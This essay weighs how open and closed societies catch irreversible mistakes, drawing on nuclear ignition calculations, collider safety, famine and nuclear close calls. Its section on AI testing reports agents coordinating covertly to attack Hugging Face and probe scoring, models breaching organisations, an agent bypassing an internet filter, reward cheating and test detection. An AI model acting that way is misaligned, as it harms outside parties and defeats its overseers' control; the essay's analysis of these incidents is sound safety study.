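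In each case someone needs the power to stop the plan. In January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that it was unsafe to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA dismissed the warning and launched, and all seven people on board died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with warnings about AI, and considers the objection that the shuttle engineers had objective probabilities, while people who worry about AI do not. It replies that the difference is one of degree. Nobody had run large statistical trials of the shuttle, and experts who assess risks usually have to work with imprecise and disputed estimates, which they can act on or choose not to.

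### Calculations nobody could safely test

In 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked what the bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and when two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can react and release energy. If the bomb heated the air enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what happened next in a 1991 interview that Horgan prints in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". His conclusion quickly persuaded Teller. Emil Konopinski later made much more detailed calculations at Los Alamos.

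The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. Hot electrons radiate energy, and because air is transparent, most of that energy escapes. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such temperatures, so the physicists deliberately assumed a very high reaction rate. The calculated losses were still larger than the gains. Three Manhattan Project scientists set out the argument in a report called LA-602, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates to 1946. By Bethe's account, the physicists had settled the question before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, but this written version came after it.

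Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain, but LA-602 was more cautious. It calculated a smaller margin of safety at higher temperatures and called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The project was secret, so only people inside it could have found a mistake in these calculations before the test. According to Bethe, even Compton never saw them. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million, though Bethe said she had completely misunderstood him. Scientists didn't have a proper public debate about the risk until the 1970s, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

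A closed group therefore reached the right answer without public scrutiny. This counts against any claim that only an open society can find such errors, although discussion within the group was fairly open. Teller could raise an alarming possibility in front of the people running the project, and Bethe could answer him with numbers. The successful test is weaker evidence for the quality of their work than it seems, because the air would not have ignited even if Bethe had made an arithmetic mistake.

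The designers of a later bomb did make a serious mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, for which scientists at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times the middle of that range. The designers had overlooked a reaction involving the bomb's lithium-7, and that reaction produced most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

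Again, only people with access to a secret weapons programme could have corrected the prediction. The islanders had no chance to question it, and neither did outside physicists, though they might have missed the reaction too.

Castle Bravo also shows a limit of the method used in LA-602. Assuming the worst about an uncertain quantity protects against getting that quantity wrong, but not against leaving out a reaction entirely. Ord and colleagues similarly say that conservative estimates are not enough, because a risk assessment also has to allow for errors in its theory, model and calculations. The designers of Castle Bravo understood the relevant theory, but their model omitted a reaction.

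Physicists assessed the dangers of particle colliders much more openly. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started running at Brookhaven in the United States, people asked whether it might produce a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have been hitting the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than any machine can produce, without destroying them. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

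The collider had been running for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out a flaw in this reasoning. Even if such disasters were common, any observers would be living on a planet that had escaped, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence that they are rare than it seems. Bostrom and Tegmark corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The conclusion held, but the collider had operated for those five years on a faulty safety argument.

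Most of the worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, was about tiny black holes. Physicists had assumed that any black holes it made would evaporate immediately, and critics asked how anyone could be sure. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a three-part answer. Several physical theories predict that the black holes would decay. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that got stuck in the Earth without doing harm. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

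Anyone who knew enough physics could check these arguments, and people outside physics could criticise the reasoning. Ord and colleagues praised the work as thorough but said it should not be the last word. CERN then ran the collider. Public criticism had made the case for safety much stronger, but the critics could not order anyone to wait. The RHIC example is more worrying, because open discussion took five years to reveal a flaw in an argument that should have been sound before the machine was switched on.

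### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is really the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, is the figure in the report. The second half of the equation multiplies the chance that the argument is flawed by the chance of catastrophe if it is. If those chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, their product is 1 in 100,000. Adding the report's one in a billion makes almost no difference, so the true risk would be about ten thousand times the reported figure.

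The table keeps the stated risk at one in a billion and varies the other two figures. Ord and colleagues use the values in the first row.

| Chance of a flawed argument | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |

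This makes the value of criticism precise. Critics who find and repair flaws reduce the chance that the argument is wrong. People can also reduce the chance of disaster if it *is* wrong, for example by adding a safeguard that doesn't depend on the same assumptions. Either step usually achieves more than refining the calculation to lower its estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they examined every paper as closely as the top journals do. Papers can also contain serious errors without being retracted. The cosmic ray analysis for RHIC had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give an overall chance of about 3 in 1,000. Some errors appear only under extreme conditions. A standard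 search program in the Java programming language had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it caused trouble only with very large lists.

They apply the formula to the LHC by supposing that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would need to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good reason to be confident that it was that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano had spoken publicly of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but says the upper limit on the risk must instead come mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

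Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every act, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. When an act has no plausible way of causing a catastrophe, not doing it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also consider the chance that their own argument is wrong. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that people should take stated risks at face value, the first row of the table would still give about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the figure in the report.

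It is harder to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and almost nobody could do so for the LHC. Any project can look reckless if a critic simply picks 1 in 100, or safe if a defender picks 1 in a billion. Using the formula makes their disagreement explicit but can't resolve it.

It also adds little when the stated risk is already large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the charge that worrying about AI is Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets their way by threatening an enormous harm with a tiny probability. It responds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If a developer admits to a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a small chance of a flaw in its reasoning barely changes the total, and the 10 per cent is already enough reason to object.

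### Tests at lower stakes

Nobody has a theory of AI systems comparable to the nuclear physics behind LA-602, so developers depend much more on tests. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy based on such tests, named after the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. A developer trains a model and looks for signs of misalignment in several largely independent ways, such as studying its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring it after release. If any of these reveals a problem, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again.

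This is very close to Popper's method. The developer treats "this model is aligned" as a conjecture, tries to refute it and discards the model if the conjecture fails. Anthropic had already done something similar on a small scale with Claude 3.7. Partly trained versions of the model sometimes cheated on programming tasks to earn a reward, and changes to the training partly fixed this. The essay claims that researchers had seen almost no natural cases of misalignment that would clearly have escaped thorough testing before release. This claim covers systems with roughly the abilities of a human expert, and the essay warns that the method may fail for systems that reason much better than people do.

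Tests can become less reliable when a developer keeps training new versions until one passes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that every version is misaligned and the tests catch 95 per cent of them. By the fourteenth attempt, the chance that at least one misaligned version has passed is slightly more than half, and the developer may then release that version because it passed. Six independent checks that each missed 40 per cent of misaligned versions would together miss only about 0.4 per cent, so the chance of a false pass after fourteen attempts would be about 6 per cent. This works only if the checks are independent, because six checks with the same blind spot are little better than one.

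Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, make the same point by comparing safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes in the slices line up. They add that human oversight must become more reliable as AI systems become more powerful, but that there are limits to how reliable anyone can make it.

A test can also mislead if the system detects that it is being tested, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated with Bob's mock dictatorship. Examining the system's internal workings as well as its behaviour helps, but a good result may still mean only that the system detected the test.

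Even a model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested may face a situation that no test covered. A developer might test one copy for an hour, then deploy thousands of copies for months, able to communicate and access valuable systems. Developers can learn from lower-stakes failures, as Carlsmith hopes, only if those failures resemble the ones that matter. Anthropic's essay acknowledges this problem and recommends that experts deliberately build misaligned models and try to get them past every check. Success would show that the checks are inadequate, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many other ways.

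Finally, the stakes of a test have to be as low as the testers think. In the summer of 2026, some of the most serious accidents happened during tests.

### The near misses of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, someone attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found four days later that a large group of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking abilities.

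METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). The roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them and, to a lesser extent, to steal the answers.

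This was a near miss in that it did limited harm but revealed a route to something much worse. It also disproved the assumption that the agents could not work together. A safety argument that relied on isolating them would have failed, however careful its other calculations were. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible nine days after the attack began, by which time an outside company, Hugging Face, had already discovered and announced it. Nine days could be too long if the agents were more capable and the target more dangerous.

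On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

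Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The earliest of these evaluations was in April. Other developers could have learned from it, but the public heard about the evaluations only after the attack on Hugging Face. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had stopped external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

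A similar failure happened again at OpenAI. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter that restricted its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

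OpenAI had corrected something after July, but it had not solved the general problem of keeping its agents within the limits it set. Its defenders could say that no single repair could be expected to do that, and that it acted faster and more broadly in September than in July. A less generous reading is that it resumed training before it understood the problem well enough. The public record isn't enough to tell which reading is right.

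The clearest success in correcting an error in advance came at the end of the month. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). In Popper's terms, OpenAI discarded the theory that the model was fit for release, and did so before the public had to live with the consequences. OpenAI's own staff ran the tests and its managers made the decision, so this is evidence that a company can correct its own mistakes, but only weak evidence that voters can correct them.

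People outside the AI companies have begun to put more pressure on them. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic and four other technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. On 5 October the New York City Council questioned witnesses from AI companies and people who had recently left them, as KSAT reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council as local governments take up safety...* (October 2026). Some executives also called for the whole industry to slow down. A hearing can reveal a danger, but by itself it doesn't oblige a developer to change anything.

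Near misses may have a larger effect if they change what people are willing to forbid. Cappelen and colleagues describe one way humanity might survive powerful AI, in which people respond to AI accidents by banning the development of more dangerous systems. They think this would be difficult because people would have to agree on the danger and then resist strong incentives to continue. After the accidents of 2026, developers paused for weeks and delayed one model, which is much less than the lasting ban the philosophers describe.

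### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument, given before a developer trains or uses a system, that the system's risks are acceptably low. It lets other people criticise the developer's reasoning. An evaluator who reads "the agents cannot communicate" can look for a way for them to do so, which she can't do if the developer has told her only that its experts are satisfied.

Ord and colleagues suggest that a risk estimate in such a document should also predict how often smaller accidents will happen, so that people can compare the prediction with experience. A developer might forecast, for example, one escape from its test environments every ten years. If that forecast is right and escapes happen independently, the chance of two or more in any given three months is about 1 in 3,000. After two escapes in one summer, the developer should conclude that its forecast was almost certainly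 wrong, along with any reassurance about larger disasters that rested on the same reasoning. Without a forecast, it could more easily describe each escape as an unlucky exception.

The formula for flawed arguments also applies to safety cases. Suppose a developer argues that a system has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe when it is flawed, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,000. If outside reviewers reduced the chance of a serious flaw to 1 in 200, the risk would fall to about 1 in 20,000. These figures are invented, but a 1 in 20 chance of a serious flaw does not seem pessimistic for a science this young.

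*Putting up Bumpers* suggests that developers may not be able to write such a confident safety case. Under its strategy, they largely give up on highly confident arguments from principle and rely on trial and error. An honest developer might therefore report a substantial risk in the safety case for a very capable model, and readers could see that risk without a formula. Someone would then have to decide whether the risk was worth taking. A regulator who can read the safety case and refuse permission has more power over that decision than voters who learn about the model after its release.

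Publishing everything would also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model might break into other systems could help someone use it to do that. Developers could instead show the full document to independent reviewers and publish a shorter version. But when fewer people see the full argument, safety depends more on those reviewers being competent and free to object.

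## Whether open societies make fewer irreversible mistakes

Critics can find a fatal flaw in a plan before anyone carries it out, but secret programmes have critics too, such as Teller in the Manhattan Project. If some mistakes are irreversible, the error-correction argument must therefore also show that open societies stop more of them in advance than closed societies do, and enough more to make up for any extra ones they start. Popper never defended this claim, because his case for democracy relied on correcting mistakes after they were made.

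### Two invented regimes

Suppose regime A is open and regime B is closed. A lets many people try things and changes its policies often, so it has a 50 per cent chance of making a serious error in any year. B has a 25 per cent chance. A corrects 90 per cent of its reversible errors and B corrects 30 per cent.

If every error is reversible, A does much better. On average it leaves 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 errors uncorrected per year, while B leaves 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. After fifty years, A would have two or three uncorrected errors and B about nine.

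Now suppose that 2 per cent of serious errors are final. A's yearly risk of a final error is 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 per cent, and B's is half that. The chance of getting through fifty years without a final error is 0.99⁵⁰ for A, about 61 per cent, and 0.995⁵⁰ for B, about 78 per cent. These chances don't depend on the correction rates, so A's would still be 61 per cent even if it corrected every reversible error.

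A can improve that figure by stopping final errors before it commits them. If its critics stop 60 per cent of them, its yearly risk falls to 0.4 per cent and its chance of lasting fifty years rises to about 82 per cent. Because A starts twice as many errors as B, it has a better chance of lasting than B once it stops more than half of its final errors.

| Assumption | A's yearly risk | B's yearly risk | A lasts 50 years | B lasts 50 years |
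|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stops any final errors | 1% | 0.5% | 61% | 78% |
| A stops 60% of its final errors | 0.4% | 0.5% | 82% | 78% |
| A stops 60% and B stops 20% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 82% | 82% |
| Neither stops any, but 5% of B's errors are final | 1% | 1.25% | 61% | 53% |

The third row matters because closed regimes also employ physicists and engineers who check each other's work. If they catch even a fifth of B's final errors, A has to catch more than 60 per cent of its own to stay ahead. The last row helps A, because rulers who can override complaints can attempt larger projects. B might therefore make fewer errors and still face a greater risk because more of them are final.

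The calculation simplifies a great deal. It keeps every probability fixed for fifty years, allows at most one serious error a year, and leaves out the possibility that an uncorrected error leads to a final one. Including that possibility would lower B's chance of surviving, because B accumulates uncorrected errors. The calculation also assumes that a final error by one regime doesn't affect the other. If a final error by either one destroyed both, they would have the same chance of lasting fifty years, about 47 per cent on the assumptions of the first row.

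All these numbers are invented, so the calculation shows only which quantities matter. The historical evidence is much better for some of these quantities than for others.

### Famine and free politics

There are good reasons to expect an open society to prevent more errors. Its engineers can object to a project without risking prison, and independent scientists can check the government's calculations. Reporters can tell ministers about failures that local officials would rather hide. Ministers who fear losing office have a reason to act on these warnings.

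The best-known evidence that open societies make fewer irreversible mistakes concerns famine. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Sen had seen the 1943 famine in British India as a child. India continued to have famines until independence in 1947, and he says they stopped suddenly once it had competing parties and a free press.

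China's economy was in many ways doing better than India's, yet China had the largest famine on record in 1958–61, after the failure of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to rapidly industrialise and collectivise the country. Nearly 30 million people died. The government did not correct its disastrous policies for three years. Sen attributes this to the lack of opposition parties in parliament, a free press and multiparty elections.

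Sen argues that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort. They mostly kill poor people who can no longer afford food, so a government can save them by creating paid work. India had no famine after its natural disaster of 1973, and neither did Zimbabwe or Botswana in the early 1980s, although all three were poor. A government can hardly avoid making the effort when it faces elections and hostile newspapers, but without them it can let people starve and stay in power.

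Sen checks this universal claim against known famines, not through a statistical comparison of democracies and dictatorships that controls for wealth or trade. One clear exception would refute it. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) challenges the claim with the Bihar famine of 1966–67, which happened in democratic India, and objects that Sen's argument relies partly on assumptions about human motivation. Whether Bihar refutes Sen depends on what counts as a "substantial" famine, and a defender could set that standard high enough to exclude it. Even so, a few disputed cases would not remove the enormous difference between India's famine record after 1947 and China's in 1958–61.

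Sen also says that political rights help to prevent economic and social disasters in general, though he admits that famine is in many ways the easiest case to analyse. Famine is also an unusually favourable case for democracy, because a failed harvest gives some warning, hungry people are easy to see, and governments already know what to do. Bostrom's existential risks have none of these features. Sen's evidence therefore supports a high correction rate for regime A, and perhaps a high rate of prevention for familiar dangers, but it provides little evidence about whether voters would make a government prevent a disaster that nobody had experienced.

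The Great Leap Forward is some evidence for the last row of the table, since one policy imposed on a whole country did more damage than most governments could do. But China recovered, and the same party stayed in power. It was not an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, so it can't show how often a closed regime's errors would be irreversible.

### The unilateralist's curse

Open societies let many people act without asking permission. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why this can be dangerous even when everyone means well. Suppose several laboratories have each discovered how to make a dangerous virus, and each has to decide whether publishing would do more good than harm. If publishing would do more harm, a single laboratory that misjudges this and publishes is enough to cause it. A harmful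 act therefore becomes more likely as more actors are able to take it alone, which is called the unilateralist's curse.

If each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of making this misjudgment, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5 per cent, the chance of harm is 5 per cent with one actor, 23 per cent with five and 40 per cent with ten, even though no actor has become more reckless. Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from a model in which each actor's estimate equals the true value of the act plus a random error. If the act is moderately harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero, each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking it beneficial. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

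They contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result often used to defend democracy. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, the majority in a large group will very probably be right. A vote follows the group's typical judgment, whereas the most optimistic member decides when anyone can act alone. If the five actors above had voted and all obeyed the result, at least three would have had to be wrong for harm to occur, and the chance of harm would have been about 0.1 per cent instead of 23.

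The curse is therefore an objection to letting people act alone, and only indirectly to democracy. A country can let its citizens criticise the government and vote it out while forbidding any single laboratory to release a virus. Scientists in an open society can also restrain themselves without waiting for a law. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for continuing the research.

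Publication is a harder problem, because criticism sometimes requires the very information that is dangerous. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it. They knew this might help other countries build the bomb, but they had a Popperian reason for publishing. They believed that secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner, was wrong to import a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 in the belief that a few could do little harm.

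The formula exaggerates the danger if actors share information, because their errors are then no longer independent. Discussion may also make each actor less likely to be wrong, but it would have to help a great deal. If free debate cut each actor's chance of error from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten actors would err would still be nearly 10 per cent, twice that of a single actor who had heard no debate. To match the single actor, each of the ten would need a chance of error of about 0.5 per cent.

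Another reply is that sensible people would allow for the curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, because actors who know they are fallible will behave more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues agree in principle. They calculate how beneficial an act should look before anyone takes it, and that threshold nearly doubles when the number of actors rises from two to four. But in practice people would have to know roughly how many others faced the same choice and be honest about their own judgment, and the least cautious person in a group is the least likely to do this.

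*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting without society's consent have done far more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the hopeless American position in Vietnam even though most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. But they answer that successes may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons.

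For irreversible mistakes, a better answer is that a society can tolerate many failed mavericks for the sake of one good one only if it survives the failures. Australia, for example, survived the introduction of rabbits. But we can learn very little from a good average record about an act whose worst outcome would prevent any further attempts.

The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse, when any one actor can block something that the others want. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto most resolutions. A constitution with many vetoes makes it harder to begin a dangerous project, which is good for safety, but also harder to pass a law that would stop one. The default therefore matters a great deal. If AI developers may proceed until a legislature forbids it, each veto in the legislature makes them harder to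 stop.

Closed regimes don't escape the unilateralist's curse by forbidding private initiative at home either. If any of twenty countries could cool the Earth by spraying sulphates into the atmosphere, nineteen might decide against it and the twentieth might go ahead. An AI race with many competitors has the same problem.

### The confidence trap

The pattern of regime A, frequent mistakes and frequent repairs, comes from one reading of Tocqueville. In *The Confidence Trap* (2013), David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, takes from him the idea that democracies make more mistakes than other systems and also correct more of them. After enough narrow escapes, Runciman argues, people in such a society come to expect another. They may grow complacent and put off dealing with problems, or grow impatient and take reckless political risks because they assume the system can survive anything.

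Runciman's first case is 1918. In the first half of the year commentators in the democracies panicked, and some admired the German general Erich Ludendorff as a man who could take decisions while Woodrow Wilson pandered to voters. By the autumn the democracies were winning. Runciman thinks they had made more mistakes during the war than Germany's military rulers, who got stuck with theirs. But the democracies failed to use their victory to build a lasting peace, because the habit of moving on that had rescued them from their errors also kept them from holding on to what they had won. He calls this account "stylized, slightly cartoonish", which seems fair, since it covers the war in a few paragraphs.

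The complacency he describes could change the result of the two-regime calculation. Suppose A stops 60 per cent of its final errors at first, but this share falls by one percentage point a year because nothing terrible has happened. Within about a decade, A's yearly risk is higher than B's. Its chance of lasting fifty years drops from 82 per cent to about 72, below B's 78. Nobody in A would have noticed, since it would still be repairing 90 per cent of its ordinary errors.

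Runciman also thinks some crises no longer leave enough time for democracies to correct themselves. In the past, a free press, courts and elections usually warned politicians before it was too late. Climate change may do its damage so long after its causes that voters react fifteen years too late. At some moments in the 2008 financial crisis, governments had only hours to act. Elections every four years suit neither kind of problem. A minister who spends money to prevent a disaster forty years away must ask today's voters to pay for something most of them will never see.

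He still thinks dictatorships have a serious weakness. They can impose solutions faster, but some will be terrible mistakes, and then they can't easily change course. He says an established democracy can experiment with autocracy in an emergency and come back, while an autocracy can't experiment with democracy and then return to autocracy.

This last claim depends heavily on the word "established". Runciman limits his argument to countries that have passed a "confidence threshold", beyond which democracy is secure. In 1933, Germany's parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it, and German democracy did not return until after the Second World War. It is hard to know in advance which democracies can safely run this experiment. If people call a democracy established partly because it survived its emergencies, the claim is nearly true by definition.

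The comparison with other regimes is also thin. *The Confidence Trap*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, says Runciman builds his history around 1918, 1933, 1947, 1962, 1974, 1989 and 2008, and admits leaving out other obvious years, such as 1938 and 1940. *Democracy in times of crisis*, in The Conversation, calls it a large flaw that he barely discusses how autocracies handle emergencies. The book has no matching set of dictatorships in crisis, so its seven crises can suggest how democracies survived but cannot show that they survive more often than dictatorships.

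Runciman later became more pessimistic about the gravest dangers. According to *[Review and notes] How Democracy Ends*, which summarises his next book on the subject, he argues that democracy cannot control existential risk. He quotes Bostrom's warning that democracies will find it hard to act decisively before a "visible demonstration" of what is at stake, when the demonstration might itself be the end. Sen's mechanism is weaker here, because voters who can see a famine will punish a government that ignores it but have much less reason to punish one that ignores a danger they cannot see.

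### Nuclear close calls under both kinds of regime

Nuclear weapons offer the nearest thing to a direct comparison, because open and closed societies have both kept large arsenals for decades. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) studied thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which someone nearly used nuclear weapons. Their report for the British research institute Chatham House, *Too Close for Comfort*, draws on declassified documents, testimony and interviews. The list below groups the incidents by the states involved.

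| States involved | Incidents | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union or Russia | 5 | Miscommunication, espionage, a technical error, a failed coup, a research rocket mistaken for something else |
| United States, Britain or Israel | 5 | Escalation during conflicts (three cases), an exercise tape mistaken for a real attack, a faulty computer chip |
| Soviet Union and United States together | 1 | A military exercise that observers misread |
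| India and Pakistan | 2 | Escalation during conflicts |

The count of five incidents on each side doesn't measure how safe each kind of regime was. That would require knowing how many weapons each side had on alert, for how long, and in how many crises. Some regimes are also hard to classify. Russia had an elected president during its 1995 rocket scare, and Pakistan had an elected government in the first of its crises with India and a military ruler in the second.

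The list also depends on what governments reveal. Lewis and colleagues say that little is publicly known about incidents involving China or North Korea, and warn readers not to take this as a sign of safety. An open society can look more dangerous only because its archives are open and its former officers talk. The same problem will affect any comparison of AI accidents. People know about the 2026 attack on Hugging Face because the victim disclosed it and outside investigators published their findings, but a similar accident in a state laboratory under censorship might never be counted.

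Democracies hide things too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Can't Trust Gov. Figures About Nuke Close Calls* (2023) reports that the Pentagon's list of accidents with American nuclear weapons contains inaccuracies and leaves out key events. The definition of such an accident is so loose that there may be hundreds more. These are accidents with the weapons themselves, which *Too Close for Comfort* doesn't count. Defence is one of the areas where irreversible mistakes are most likely and where open societies have chosen to be most secretive, as they were with Castle Bravo. A country may deserve Sen's praise for how it handles food and still keep its most dangerous projects away from the press and voters. If governments come to treat advanced AI as a military secret, the advantage of openness could disappear where it is most needed.

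These incidents are also awkward for a theory based on institutions because, as Lewis and colleagues find, individuals "saved the day" on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol or political guidance. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. He had a few minutes and his own doubts to go on, with no free press or opposition party to help him. Chatham House has also studied this false alarm in detail, along with the misread exercise later that year and the 1995 rocket scare, to examine how people judge such situations under uncertainty.

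The incidents show that both systems sometimes relied on one person. An officer's doubts may be more useful in a society that does not punish them, and a society's openness may influence what its soldiers are willing to say, but the incidents do not establish either.

The closed regime did not always limit the decision to a few people either. In October 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent four submarines to the Atlantic, and they arrived the week the American blockade of Cuba began. Lewis and Aghlani (2016) say in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* that all four had authority to launch a nuclear attack without central command. If each crew had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that war had begun, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 19 per cent. A dictatorship can create a version of the unilateralist's curse by delegating a decision to people who can't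 consult one another.

The attempt by Soviet hardliners to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 does support Popper's view of how rulers should leave office. During the coup attempt, the normal command structure for Soviet nuclear weapons broke down. A country that can replace its leaders by election has less need of coups, and so fewer times when nobody is sure who controls the weapons. The case is suggestive, but a single coup can't establish how large the benefit is.

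### A record with no final mistakes in it

Sen, Runciman and researchers who study nuclear close calls all describe societies that survived. China's famine ended, the democracies won in 1918, and none of the thirteen nuclear incidents led to an explosion. Such cases can show how often errors begin and how well people repair them, which are two of the quantities in the calculation, but they show very little about how many errors would be irreversible or how many of those each regime would stop.

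Part of the problem is the small number of cases. If each of the thirteen incidents had carried a 20 per cent risk of ending in the use of nuclear weapons, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of all thirteen ending safely. For the five incidents that involved only the Soviet Union or Russia, the risk could have been 45 per cent each, with about the same chance of all five ending safely. The same is true of the five involving the United States, Britain or Israel. The record could therefore look the same even if one kind of regime had been several times as likely as the other to turn a close call into a catastrophe.

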